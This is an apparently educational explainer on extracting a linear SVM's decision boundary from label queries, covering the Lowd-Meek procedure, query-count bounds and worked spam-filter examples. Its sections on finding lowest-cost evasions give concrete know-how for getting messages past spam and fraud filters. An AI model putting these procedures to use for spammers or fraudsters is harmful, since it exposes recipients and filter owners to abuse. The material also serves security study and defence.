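# Recovering a linear SVM's decision boundary from its answers: methods, query counts, consequences and defences

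## What a linear SVM reveals when it answers a query

A linear support vector machine (linear SVM) is a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes by checking which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Linear SVMs have long been a common way to classify text, including spam. Their owners often keep the boundary secret, either because they charge for predictions or because a spammer who knew it could write messages that get past the filter. Yet anyone who can submit inputs they choose and see the labels can often work out where the boundary lies. Security researchers call this model extraction, which means reconstructing a model, or a close copy of it, from its answers to queries.

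### The classifier

An input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one per feature. The SVM has one weight per feature, w = (w₁, …, wₙ), and a constant b, the offset. It computes w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and labels x positive if the result is above zero and negative otherwise. The points where the result is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line with two features and a plane with three.

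Suppose a spam filter uses two features, links per hundred words (x₁) and names from the recipient's address book per hundred words (x₂). It is trained on two spam messages, at (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two legitimate ones, at (1, 2) and (1, 4). Infinitely many lines separate the two classes, and SVM training picks the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the classes. The closest opposing messages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the chosen line runs halfway between them, at right angles to the segment that joins them. By convention, w and b are scaled so that the score w·x + b equals +1 on the spam edge of the strip and −1 on the other, which gives w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −1. Links raise the score, familiar names lower it, and the filter blocks messages with a positive score. A message with two links and one name per hundred words scores 1.6 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the filter blocks it.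 With a second name per hundred words, the score falls to −0.2 and the message goes through.

The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Here the width is about 2.24, the distance between (3, 1) and (1, 2). Those two messages are the support vectors, the training points that determine the margin; removing the other two would not move the line. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to classes that no flat boundary separates cleanly. Training then minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ, where ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls short of its own class's edge of the margin and C sets how heavily those shortfalls are penalised. After training, w and b alone determine every label, but w is a weighted sum of support vectors, so it retains some information about the training data.

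### Labels and scores

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) gave the standard definition of a membership query, in which the learner submits an element and is told whether it belongs to an unknown set. For a linear SVM, the unknown set is every point on the positive side of the decision boundary, and the answer is the point's label, which is one bit.

Many deployed systems return a confidence score with the label, a number that reflects how far the input lies from the boundary. The spam filter above gives the same label to the messages at (2, 1) and (5, 1), but w·x + b is 0.2 for the first and 2.6 for the second. If the filter returned those sums, each answer would give a linear equation in the unknown weights and offset, and n + 1 well-chosen queries would be enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reviewed five machine-learning services in *Stealing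 Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and found that four returned some kind of score with the label. An SVM does not produce class probabilities on its own, so a deployer who wants them has to fit a separate curve that converts w·x + b into a number between 0 and 1.

### Origins of the problem

Angluin had in mind a program that questions a cooperative human expert. The hostile version of the problem came out of work on spam and fraud. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied an opponent who alters data to evade a classifier, and they assumed that this opponent knew the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied what an opponent could find out by sending membership queries. They gave efficient procedures against linear classifiers and named linear SVMs as an example. In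 2016 Tramèr and colleagues extended the question to cloud services that sell predictions, where the attacker may be a paying customer and may want the model itself.

### What the attacker has at the start

In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of feature values, and has one positive and one negative example. Some of these assumptions overstate the attacker's abilities much more than others do.

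The easiest assumption to accept is that the attacker has one example from each class. A spammer already has blocked messages and can copy a legitimate one from any inbox.

An attacker can realistically know the features a prediction service uses, because the service has to give customers a list of inputs and their types before they can use it. A spam filter comes with no such list. Lowd and Meek trained filters with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, and let their simulated spammer work with at most 23,000 of those features, all ordinary dictionary words. Tramèr and colleagues make a related distinction between direct queries, in which the attacker submits the feature values, and indirect queries, in which the attacker submits a raw object such as an email and the service computes the features. With indirect queries, it can be hard to change one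 feature without changing others.

The attack model's most generous assumption is that the attacker can choose any input, which Lowd and Meek call "an idealization". A prediction service will usually score any valid input. A spammer can come close to this freedom by opening an account behind the target filter and sending it test messages, which is the scenario Lowd and Meek simulated. In other settings, the input has to exist in the world first. Angluin gave the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a learner may know which features to test but be unable to produce an X-ray that has them. A card fraudster's query is an attempted purchase, which costs money and may get the card blocked.

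Restrictions of this kind sometimes blocked the simulated attacker in the spam experiment. To find a first feature whose change flipped the label, the attacker could only swap words in the message body. It found none in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against another. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer would get past this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, which seems right, though they did not test it.

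The model also assumes that the classifier answers consistently and does not change during the attack. Lowd and Meek listed noisy classifiers and frequently retrained ones among their open questions.

### What the attacker wants

The least ambitious goal is evasion, which means getting one input past the classifier at the lowest possible cost. Lowd and Meek measure the cost as a weighted sum of changes, Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the message the attacker would ideally send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Suppose the ideal message is at (3, 1), where w·x + b = 1. The spammer has to reduce w·x + b by 1, which takes either 1.25 fewer links or 2.5 more familiar names per hundred words. Which change has the lower cost depends on how much the spammer values a link. For this message, the spammer doesn't need to know where the boundary lies further away.

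A customer who would rather not pay per prediction wants a copy that agrees with the original on nearly all the inputs the customer cares about. The copy may be wrong where no real input falls, and it need not be a linear SVM. This goal closely matches a criterion from learning theory that Angluin describes as "probably approximately correct" identification, which requires that, with high probability, the learner's guess differs from the truth on only a small share of inputs drawn from a given distribution.

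She contrasts it with exact identification, which here means recovering the boundary itself. An attacker who has the boundary can label any input offline and compute the smallest change that gets any message past the classifier, so this goal includes the other two. Achieving those two does not necessarily give the attacker the boundary, and Tramèr and colleagues judge extraction to be harder than evasion in general. For a linear SVM with continuous features the difference is small, because Lowd and Meek's procedure for finding small evasive changes also estimates the weights. The difference is larger with yes-or-no features.

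### What labels leave open

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of w·x + b at any x. The weights (0.8, −0.4) with offset −1 therefore give every message the same label as the weights (4, −2) with offset −5, and membership queries can't distinguish them. The SVM has n + 1 parameters, but only their ratios and signs affect the labels. An attacker therefore picks a scale, for instance by setting one weight to 1 or −1, or by dividing w and b by ‖w‖.

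Without the scale, an outsider cannot work out the margin. A second filter with support vectors at (2.2, 1.4) and (1.8, 1.6) would have the same boundary as the first, because the two pairs share a midpoint and lie along the same direction. In the conventional scaling, though, the second filter has w = (4, −2) and b = −5, and its margin is about 0.45 wide instead of 2.24. The first filter learned from well-separated classes and the second from classes that nearly touch, but an outsider who sees only labels cannot tell which filter is which.

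The labels don't reveal calibrated probabilities either, for the same reason. Suppose both owners convert the sum s = w·x + b into a probability of spam with the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The first filter then gives the message at (2, 1) a 55% probability and the second gives it 73%, but both label it "spam".

Someone who has recovered the boundary can still rank all inputs from safest to most suspicious just as the owner's scores would, provided those scores rise steadily with w·x + b. Scaling cancels out of the ordinary distance from an input to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so both filters put the message at (2, 1) about 0.22 from the line. The conversion from distance to percentage, however, stays hidden.

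### Measuring success

Because the scale of the weights is arbitrary, the true weights w and the recovered weights ŵ can be compared only after they are scaled to the same length. Two numbers then describe the error. The first is the angle θ between w and ŵ, given by cos θ = w·ŵ/(‖w‖‖ŵ‖). The second is the offset error, |b/‖w‖ − b̂/‖ŵ‖|, which is the distance between the true and recovered boundaries if their directions match. The angle depends on the units of the features. Counting links per thousand words instead of per hundred changes θ without changing any label, so θ means little unless the features are on comparable scales.

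Disagreement avoids that problem. It is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, that the copy and the original label differently. Tramèr and colleagues report it both for held-out real data and for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, where 10,000 draws gave stable estimates. In their label-only attacks on multiclass logistic regression (a linear model for more than two classes), disagreement was lower on real data than on uniform inputs for every method they tried, and they inferred that real inputs tend to lie far from the boundaries. The same is likely true of an SVM, since training pushes the boundary away from the data. Low disagreement on realistic inputs therefore suggests that a copy will serve a customer who wants free predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the copy will serve a spammer, whose messages have to fall close to the boundary.

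In one clean case the angle determines the disagreement exactly. Let both boundaries pass through the origin, and let the distribution of inputs be symmetric under rotation, as a standard Gaussian is (independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1). Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf (2026), in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions*, prove for the Gaussian that the disagreement is θ/π, by an argument that needs no quantum theory:

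1. Both labels depend only on w·x and ŵ·x, so it is enough to look at the shadow that x casts on the plane containing w and ŵ.
2. In that plane each boundary is a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at angle θ.
3. The labels differ exactly when the shadow falls between the lines, in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ.
4. By symmetry the shadow is equally likely to point in any direction, so it lands in a wedge with probability 2θ/2π = θ/π.

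An angle of 1.8 degrees thus means 1% disagreement. If the true weights are (2, −1) and the attacker recovers (2, −0.9), the angle is about 2.3 degrees, so a 10% error in one weight changes about 1.3% of the labels. Real features are rarely rotation-symmetric, so θ/π is usually only a rule of thumb.

With non-zero offsets, a copy can agree with the SVM on nearly every input without having similar parameters. Small errors in the parameters do still guarantee few wrong labels. For Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length 1, Krivcenko and colleagues bound the disagreement by ½‖w − ŵ‖ + |b − b̂|/√(2π). But if the boundary lies three standard deviations from the centre of the data, the SVM flags about one input in 740, so a copy that never flags anything agrees with it 99.87% of the time. Krivcenko and colleagues show that a single query at the origin is enough to produce such a constant copy,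 with disagreement at most ε, whenever the boundary is at least √(2 ln(1/ε)) from the centre. Similarly, if a fraud detector flags one transaction in a thousand, an attacker could match it on 99.9% of transactions without learning any of its weights.

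## The Lowd-Meek procedure, step by step

The procedure that Lowd and Meek published in 2005 measures the weights using only labels. The attacker chooses a suitable starting point and, for each feature, changes only that feature from that point until the label flips. The distance covered is inversely proportional to the feature's weight. The features have to be continuous, meaning the attacker can submit any real value, including a negative one.

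### Finding a first feature

The attacker starts with a positive example x⁺ and a negative example x⁻. They copy x⁺ and change the copy's features one at a time to their values in x⁻, querying the SVM after each change. The last change turns the copy into x⁻, so the label must flip at some point. The inputs just before and just after the flip differ in a single feature, f. Lowd and Meek call this pair a sign witness, and finding it takes at most n queries.

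Let s⁺ be the positive member of the pair and s⁻ the negative one, so w·s⁺ + b > 0 and w·s⁻ + b ≤ 0. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels b and every feature except f, which leaves w_f(s⁺_f − s⁻_f) > 0. The weight w_f is therefore nonzero and has the same sign as s⁺_f − s⁻_f.

A spammer facing the filter with weights (0.8, −0.4) and offset −1 might start with a blocked message at (5, 1) and a legitimate one at (1, 4). Raising the familiar names from 1 to 4 gives (5, 4), which scores 1.4, so the filter still blocks it. Cutting the links from 5 to 1 then gives the legitimate message. The messages at (5, 4) and (1, 4) are a sign witness for links, and they show that links count against a message. The spammer still doesn't know the sign of the weight on names, because the message could stay blocked whether that weight is positive, negative or zero.

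The attacker then fixes the scale by setting w_f to 1 or −1, so all the other weights will be relative to w_f.

### Setting up a known gap

The attacker now bisects along f by querying the midpoint between s⁻ and s⁺, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. The search stops at a negative point whose gap, |w·x + b|, is below ε/4, where ε is a precision the attacker chose in advance. The attacker can work out beforehand how many queries this will take because, with w_f at 1 or −1, the gaps of s⁺ and s⁻ add up to the difference between their values of f, and each query halves the remaining interval.

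The attacker next changes feature f by one unit to move the point further into the negative side. Since w_f has size 1, this adds exactly 1 to the gap, which now lies between 1 and 1 + ε/4. All later measurements start from this point, because at the boundary the slightest move in the right direction would flip the label, whatever the feature's weight.

### One line search per feature

At the base point, the sum w·x + b is −g, where g is the gap. Moving feature i by a distance t changes the sum to −g + wᵢt, which is zero when t = g/wᵢ. Since g is almost exactly 1, the weight wᵢ is almost exactly 1/t for that value of t, and has the same sign.

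The attacker doesn't know how far away the crossing is, so they try distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the label flips, then bisect the interval between the last two. Then they go back to the base point and do the same for the next feature.

If feature i has a weight of zero, this doubling never ends. Lowd and Meek prevent that with a second number, δ, a lower limit on the ratio between the sizes of any two non-zero weights. Because w_f has size 1, every other non-zero weight has size at least δ, so its crossing is at most about 1/δ away. Before each line search, the attacker queries the two points at distance 1/δ from the base, one in each direction along feature i. If both get the same label, the attacker records a weight of zero. If they get different labels, the weight is non-zero and the attacker knows which way to search.

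The procedure as Lowd and Meek list it recovers only the weights w. An attacker can then compute the offset b without another query. Any point z on the boundary satisfies w·z + b = 0, and the first bisection has already found one, so b = −w·z.

### A worked example

In this example, the hidden SVM has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The attacker knows only that (2, 0, 0) is positive and (0, 0, 0) is negative. They set δ = 1/8 and halve the interval ten times in each bisection.

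| Stage | What the attacker does | Result | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign witness | Compares the two examples, which differ only in x₁ | w₁ is positive, so set it to 1 | 0 |
| Bisection | Halves the interval from 0 to 2 along x₁ | Crossing at x₁ = 0.5 | 10 |
| Step back | Moves to (−0.5, 0, 0) | Gap of 1 | 0 |
| Search along x₂ | Tests 8 and −8, then −1, −2 and −4, then bisects | Crossing at −2, weight −0.5 | 15 |
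| Search along x₃ | Tests 8 and −8, then 1, 2 and 4, then bisects | Crossing at 4, weight 0.25 | 15 |

The crossings match the hidden parameters. At (−0.5, 0, 0) the true sum is 2 × (−0.5) − 1 = −2, which is a gap of 1 on the attacker's scale because the attacker's w₁ is half the true value. Along x₂ the sum is −2 − x₂, which is zero at x₂ = −2. Along x₃ it is −2 + 0.5x₃, which is zero at x₃ = 4. The boundary point (0.5, 0, 0) gives an offset of −0.5. The attacker's weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) and offset −0.5 are half the true values, so they describe the same boundary.

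The total is 40 queries, or ten for each of the four parameters. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, calls this procedure the witness-finding attack and reports that it takes 11 or more queries per parameter.

After ten halvings, the attacker knows that one crossing lies between −2 and about −2.002 along x₂, and the other between 4 and about 4.004 along x₃. An attacker who chose the far end of each interval would get weights of (1, −0.4995, 0.2498), a vector about 0.02 degrees from the true one.

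### Choosing ε and δ

The precision ε appears in two places, the gap at the base point and each line search. Halving ε adds one query to each of the n line searches, so the three-feature attacker could double the precision with three more queries.

Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the attacker may not know a safe value for δ. If δ is too large, the zero test discards real weights. If it is too small, the test still takes two queries per feature but needs more extreme inputs. With δ at one in a million, the attacker has to submit values a million units from the base point, which a real service may reject. Small weights also take more queries to measure, because the doubling has further to go. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) put the number of queries on the order of n·log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the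 smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector.

Taken literally, the zero test can miss a small nonzero weight. In the example, the smallest ratio between two weights is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the definition allows δ = 0.25. The test for x₃ then uses the points at 4 and −4. The first lies exactly on the boundary, where the SVM answers "negative", and the second is also negative, so the attacker would wrongly record a weight of zero. A gap slightly above 1 at the base point also makes the test miss weights just above the limit set by δ. Testing at a distance of (1 + ε/4)/δ instead of 1/δ fixes both problems without extra queries.

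Krivcenko and colleagues use the same geometry without needing a zero test. They fix one direction p that crosses the boundary and define the height h(z) as the distance from a point z to the boundary along p. This height is h(0) − (w·z)/(w·p), so its slope in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. They built a quantum algorithm on this, but an attacker without a quantum computer can use it too, with p along the first feature. In the example, the crossing along x₁ is at 0.5 when the other features are zero. Setting x₂ to 1 moves it to 1, and setting x₃ to 1 instead moves it to 0.25. The shifts are +0.5 and −0.25, and reversing their signs gives the weights −0.5 and 0.25.

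A feature with zero weight does not move the crossing, so the attacker needs no δ and no extreme test points. But the error in each shift has a fixed size, which can make a tiny weight indistinguishable from zero, whereas Lowd and Meek's line searches measure every weight they find to the same relative precision.

### Why the error stays within 1 + ε

Lowd and Meek prove (Theorem 5.1) that an attacker with one example of each class and a valid δ can find every weight, on the chosen scale, to within a factor of 1 + ε. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two examples.

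The path from x⁺ to x⁻ begins and ends with different labels, so at least one step flips the label, and the feature changed in that step has a non-zero weight. Along any straight line, w·x + b changes at a constant rate, so the label flips at most once and bisection closes in on the only crossing. This puts the gap at the base point between 1 and 1 + ε/4.

Each line search finds the distance g/wᵢ to within a factor of 1 + ε/4. The attacker takes the reciprocal as if g were exactly 1, which can introduce another factor of 1 + ε/4. Together, the errors amount to at most (1 + ε/4)², or 1 + ε/2 + ε²/16. This is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8, which is far larger than an attacker would want. Finding the sign witness takes at most n queries, and the length of each line search grows with the logarithms of 1/ε and of the ratio between w_f and wᵢ.

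An error in the gap divides all the other weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay correct and only their size relative to w_f is off, while an error in a line search affects one weight. The theorem doesn't cover the offset, whose error can be larger. The offset's error combines the errors of all the weights, each multiplied by the corresponding coordinate of the boundary point, so a feature with values in the millions can turn a small relative error into a large shift. Measuring each feature from a typical value instead of from zero avoids most of this problem.

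The guarantee also requires every answer to be right. After one wrong label, a bisection keeps the half that doesn't contain the crossing, and the remaining queries in that search are wasted. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the procedure works only without noise.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran the procedure against linear classifiers trained on three public datasets. They measured the length of the difference between the true and recovered weight vectors, with the true vector scaled to length 1. The error was 0.071 on the wine data, 0.162 on the breast cancer data and 0.665 on the digits data. If both vectors have length 1, those errors correspond to angles of roughly 4, 9 and 39 degrees. With every weight within 1% of its true value, the angle would be below 0.6 degrees, so the runs must have used a coarse ε, discarded real weights as zero or departed from the theorem's conditions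 in some other way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark that the procedure was not designed to minimise this kind of error. Their results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that an implementation can fall well short of its guarantee.

The proof also needs a flat boundary. Tramèr and colleagues proposed extending the procedure to SVMs with polynomial kernels. Their boundaries are curved but become flat once powers and products of the features are added as extra features, and the same procedure would then be run on the longer list. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an attacker can't always submit the inputs this requires. For example, no input has x₁ = 2 and x₁² = 5, so an attacker can't run a line search along x₁² alone.

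### What "exact" means

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* credits the procedure with "exact extraction of weights", but it recovers the weights only up to scale, as does any method that uses only labels.

Recovering the weights exactly also requires them to have a finite number of digits. If the classifier's encoded length is size(c), no parameter can be larger than 2^size(c) and no non-zero parameter can be smaller than 2^(−size(c)), so the ratio between two non-zero weights is at least 2^(−2·size(c)). Lowd and Meek set both ε and δ to this lower bound and conclude that an attacker who knows size(c) gets the exact weights.

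In the simplest case, every weight is a whole number of at most s binary digits, so the ratio between two of them is a fraction p/q with both p and q below 2^s. Two different fractions p/q and p′/q′ differ, relative to the second, by |pq′ − p′q|/(p′q). The numerator is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1, and the denominator is less than 2^(2s). Different ratios are therefore more than one part in 2^(2s) apart. Once the attacker has narrowed a ratio to an interval smaller than that, only one candidate remains, and the attacker can replace the approximation with the true value.

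In the worked example, suppose the attacker knows that the weights are proportional to whole numbers no larger than 4. The search along x₂ narrows the size of the ratio to between 0.4995 and 0.5. The only fraction in that range with a numerator and denominator no larger than 4 is 1/2, so ten halvings are enough to find the size exactly.

If the weights can be any real numbers, the procedure can only approximate them, though as closely as the attacker likes. Each label is one bit, and no finite number of bits can single out one real number from a continuous range.

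Ordinary software falls in between. A standard 64-bit floating-point weight has 53 significant binary digits, so by the argument above, telling every possible ratio apart could take about 106 digits. An input in the same format can locate a crossing to only about 53 digits, and rounding errors inside the SVM make labels unreliable close to the boundary. A line search will therefore usually not recover the stored weights exactly. This gives the owner little protection, because the copy disagrees with the original only on inputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary.

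### From weights to a cheap evasion

Lowd and Meek wanted the weights in order to evade the classifier at the lowest cost, where the cost of changing the ideal message xᵃ to x is Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|. Theorem 5.2 states that linear classifiers with continuous features are "ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable" under costs of this kind, where ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering. This means that, for any ε the attacker chooses, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an input that the classifier labels negative and whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

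The proof starts from the fact that an attacker can evade the classifier at minimum cost by changing only one feature. Each unit of cost used on feature i moves w·x + b by |wᵢ|/aᵢ. If the attacker changes several features, the movement per unit of cost is an average of their ratios, which can't exceed the highest one. Lowd and Meek's poster summarises the argument as changing only the feature with the highest weight-to-cost ratio and using line searches to find it.

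Suppose the attacker's ideal input is (2, 0, 0), where the true sum is 3. If every feature costs 1 per unit, the ratios are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the best choice is to lower x₁ by 1.5, which costs 1.5. If x₁ costs 4 per unit and the others still cost 1, the ratios become 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The best choice is then to raise x₂ by 3, which costs 3. Doing half of each, by lowering x₁ by 0.75 and raising x₂ by 1.5, would cost 4.5. The recovered weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) lead to the same choices, because halving all the ratios doesn't change their order.

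The full evasion procedure estimates the weights to within 1 + ε/4 and picks the feature with the highest estimated ratio. It then runs one more line search, from xᵃ along that feature, to find how large the change has to be. The estimated weights affect only the choice of feature, and the attacker never needs the offset. If two features have nearly equal ratios, the attacker may choose the slightly worse one and lose a little by it, but the last search still ends on the negative side. Lowd and Meek bound the total loss by the same (1 + ε/4)².

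The attacker doesn't have to guess δ either. Lowd and Meek replace it with the smallest ratio between two costs, aᵢ/aⱼ. If the ratio of a feature's weight to w_f is smaller than that, the feature's weight-to-cost ratio must be below that of f. It can't be the best feature to change, so the attacker can safely treat its weight as zero.

In the worked example, this lets the attacker find the lowest-cost evasion with 14 queries, instead of the 40 needed to copy the model. With equal costs, δ is 1, and the zero tests use four points, each one unit away from (−0.5, 0, 0). All four are negative, so the attacker records zero for both x₂ and x₃ and chooses x₁. The first bisection already located the boundary along x₁. The recorded weights, (1, 0, 0), would make a poor copy of the model.

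### Why Lowd and Meek did not aim for a copy

Lowd and Meek define success only in terms of adversarial cost, not by the usual standard for a copy, which is how often it agrees with the original model on inputs from some distribution. Their attacker writes the inputs and needs only one that gets through, so average agreement on other people's inputs matters little.

One of their examples shows how much the two goals can differ. A classifier on n yes-or-no features labels exactly two inputs negative. A copy that labels everything positive is wrong on only those two of the 2ⁿ inputs, so it is nearly perfect by the usual standard. But it doesn't help an attacker who already has one of the negative inputs and wants the other because it has a lower adversarial cost. Without a lucky guess, the attacker may have to try a number of inputs exponential in n.

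The problem is also trivial if all inputs cost the attacker the same, because the negative example they started with is already a cheapest evasion and they need no queries. Evasion is sometimes feasible even when learning the classifier is not, as Lowd and Meek show for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features. Copying the classifier is still worth the extra queries for an attacker who has many different messages to send or whose costs keep changing.

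In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the idea by dropping the weight estimates. They proved that if the positive region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, some lowest-cost evasion changes only one feature. Every input at a given cost from xᵃ is a weighted average of corner points that each differ from xᵃ in one feature. If all the corners are positive, every input at that cost is positive too.

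Their attacker can therefore query the corners at some trial cost. If any corner is negative, the minimum evasion cost is no higher than the trial cost, and if all are positive, it is higher. The next trial cost is the geometric mean of the current lower and upper bounds. Starting from (2, 0, 0) with equal costs, an attacker who knows that the minimum cost lies between 1 and 2 gets within 1% of the true value, 1.5, in seven rounds. For linear classifiers, a refined version of this search needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's procedure. In the example, the attacker learns almost nothing about x₂ and x₃ except that neither has a weight noticeably larger than that of x₁.

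## How many queries are needed, and which methods need fewer

Copying the three-feature SVM took 40 queries. Some methods need fewer, but a counting argument proves a minimum number of queries for any attacker who sees only labels.

### The minimum

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, so b = 0 and the attacker only has to find the direction of w. Each query can depend on earlier labels, but the attacker's final answer depends only on the sequence of labels. There are at most 2^q sequences of q labels, so the attacker can give at most 2^q different answers.

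With two features, the possible directions form a circle of 2π radians. Each estimate is within ε radians of only those directions on an arc of length 2ε, so covering the circle takes at least π/ε estimates, or 315 for ε = 0.01. Each sequence of labels leads to one estimate, and eight labels give only 256 sequences, so the attacker needs at least nine queries.

With n features, the directions form the surface of a sphere, and the share of that surface within ε of any one estimate is at most ½εⁿ⁻¹. The attacker therefore needs at least 2/εⁿ⁻¹ possible estimates to cover the sphere, which takes at least 1 + (n − 1)·log₂(1/ε) queries. For 100 features and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 659. If the offset is also unknown, the number of distinguishable boundaries rises to about (1/ε)ⁿ and the minimum to about n·log₂(1/ε), or 664 in this example.

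An attacker who stops k queries short of the minimum and guesses can be right for at most one direction in 2^k. If all directions are equally likely, stopping ten queries short leaves at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

Krivcenko and colleagues state the bound as "on the order of n·log(1/ε)" and note that it holds even for boundaries through the origin. They credit Hopkins and colleagues (2020) with a method that matches it to within a constant factor. Their own quantum algorithm needs only on the order of log(n/ε) queries, but the attacker must be able to query the SVM in quantum superposition, which ordinary prediction services don't offer.

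The minimum assumes that each answer is one bit and that the attacker knows nothing about the weights beforehand. An attacker who knows that each of 100 weights is −1, 0 or 1 has at most 3¹⁰⁰ candidates to tell apart, which lowers the minimum from the counting argument to 159 queries. A confidence score carries many bits, so the minimum doesn't apply to services that return confidence scores.

### Why it helps to invent inputs

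Someone who can't choose the inputs and only sees labels for random ones needs far more of them. For Gaussian inputs and a boundary through the origin, Krivcenko and colleagues put the number on the order of n/ε. Leaving out constant factors, that is 10,000 random examples for 100 features and ε = 0.01, compared with 664 chosen queries. At ε = 0.0001, it is 1,000,000 random examples compared with 1,329 chosen queries.

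Random examples become less informative as the copy improves. Once the copy agrees with the original 99% of the time, only about one random input in a hundred gets a label that the copy did not predict. An attacker who chooses the inputs can query only those whose labels are still uncertain.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that, with two or more features, an attacker who can only choose queries from a collection of genuine inputs may still need on the order of 1/ε queries. The argument places the inputs on a curve. Suppose 1,000 messages are evenly spaced around a circle and the boundary separates exactly one from the rest. Each query that misses that message rules out only one candidate, so the attacker may need 999 queries to identify it.

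An attacker who can invent inputs would instead query points far outside the circle. The boundary's offset from the circle's centre is small compared with that distance, so nearly half of all directions are positive. Bisecting on the angle finds the odd message in about a dozen queries.

This is a worst case, and a collection of genuine inputs can be much more useful when the data are spread evenly. But the methods with good guarantees need a collection whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015, *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*). A spammer who wants a very accurate copy would need a very large archive of messages, even if they submitted only a few.

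### What the Lowd-Meek procedure costs

The Lowd-Meek procedure runs one line search per feature, so the total number of queries is roughly the number of features times the queries per search. With 100 features, a precision of 1%, and weights about one-eighth the size of the first weight, each line search takes two queries for the zero test, about four for the doubling and nine for the bisection, or 15 in all. Ninety-nine of these searches take 1,485 queries. Finding the first feature takes up to 100 more and setting up the known gap about 11, for a total of about 1,600.

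When every weight is within 1% of its true value, the angle is off by at most 0.01 radians, so this total is comparable with the minimum of 664. The procedure needs about 2.4 times that many queries, and the ratio is higher when the weights are smaller.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure's query count in a table as O(log(1/ε) + size(c)), where size(c) reflects how large or small a parameter can be. The expression has no factor for the number of features because it counts the queries needed for one weight, so reading it as the total would badly underestimate how many queries the attack needs. If the weights lie between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2¹⁰ in size and ε is 0.01, the expression comes to about 17, whether the SVM has three features or 3,000. Seventeen labels can distinguish at most 131,072 boundaries, far too few to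 recover 100 weights at 1% precision.

### Solving for the boundary from points on it

The attacker can find a point z on the boundary by bisecting between any positive input and any negative input, rather than searching along one feature at a time. Each such point gives a linear equation, w·z + b = 0, in n + 1 unknowns. The overall scale of w and b is arbitrary, so n independent equations determine the boundary. The label of any input off the boundary then shows which side is positive.

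For the two-feature spam filter, bisecting between (3, 1) and (1, 2) leads to the boundary point (2, 1.5), and bisecting between (4, 1) and (1, 4) leads to (2.5, 2.5). The equations are:

- 2w₁ + 1.5w₂ + b = 0
- 2.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ + b = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0. Setting w₁ to 1 gives w₂ = −0.5 and b = −1.25, which are the filter's weights (0.8, −0.4) and bias (−1), all divided by 0.8.

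This works badly if the boundary points are too close together. Suppose the two bisections miss the boundary by 0.01 on opposite sides. The two points above are 1.12 apart, so the recovered line is tilted by about 1 degree. If the second point had been (2.05, 1.6), only 0.11 from the first, the same misses would tilt the line by about 10 degrees.

With more features, boundary points can be far apart and still determine the boundary poorly. For instance, three points that lie almost on one line barely determine a plane. To measure this, the attacker can subtract one boundary point from each of the others, put the differences in a matrix and compute its smallest singular value, which is close to zero when the differences are nearly linearly dependent. The error in the direction of w is at most about the combined bisection error divided by that value. The attacker can compensate with more bisection,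 since seven extra halvings per point reduce the bisection error by a factor of 128. For 100 features that takes 700 extra queries, and replacing the worst points with crossings along new lines may take fewer.

If a feature has the same value in all the attacker's examples, more bisection won't recover its weight. Every point between those examples shares that value, so the equations can't separate the feature's weight from the offset. The copy would still correctly label inputs that have that value.

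For 100 features and ten halvings per point, the method takes 1,000 queries if the points are well spread. It is better than the Lowd-Meek procedure when extreme inputs would be rejected or attract attention, because every query lies between two inputs the attacker already has. It also suits an SVM with many small weights. If a feature has a small weight, changing that feature alone reaches the boundary only far away, but the weight has little effect on where the boundary crosses a line between two ordinary examples.

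### Removing the offset

The methods that need the fewest queries are designed for boundaries through the origin. An attacker can convert any linear boundary to this form by adding a constant feature. If x′ = (x, 1) and w′ = (w, b), then w′·x′ = w·x + b, so an SVM with n features and an offset becomes one with n + 1 features and no offset.

The service still accepts only the original n features, which amounts to fixing the last coordinate at 1, so the attacker has to convert each query. Suppose the attacker needs the label of (u, t), where u is the first n coordinates and t is the last. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its label, but a negative number reverses it. For any nonzero t, the attacker can therefore submit u/t and reverse the returned label if t is negative.

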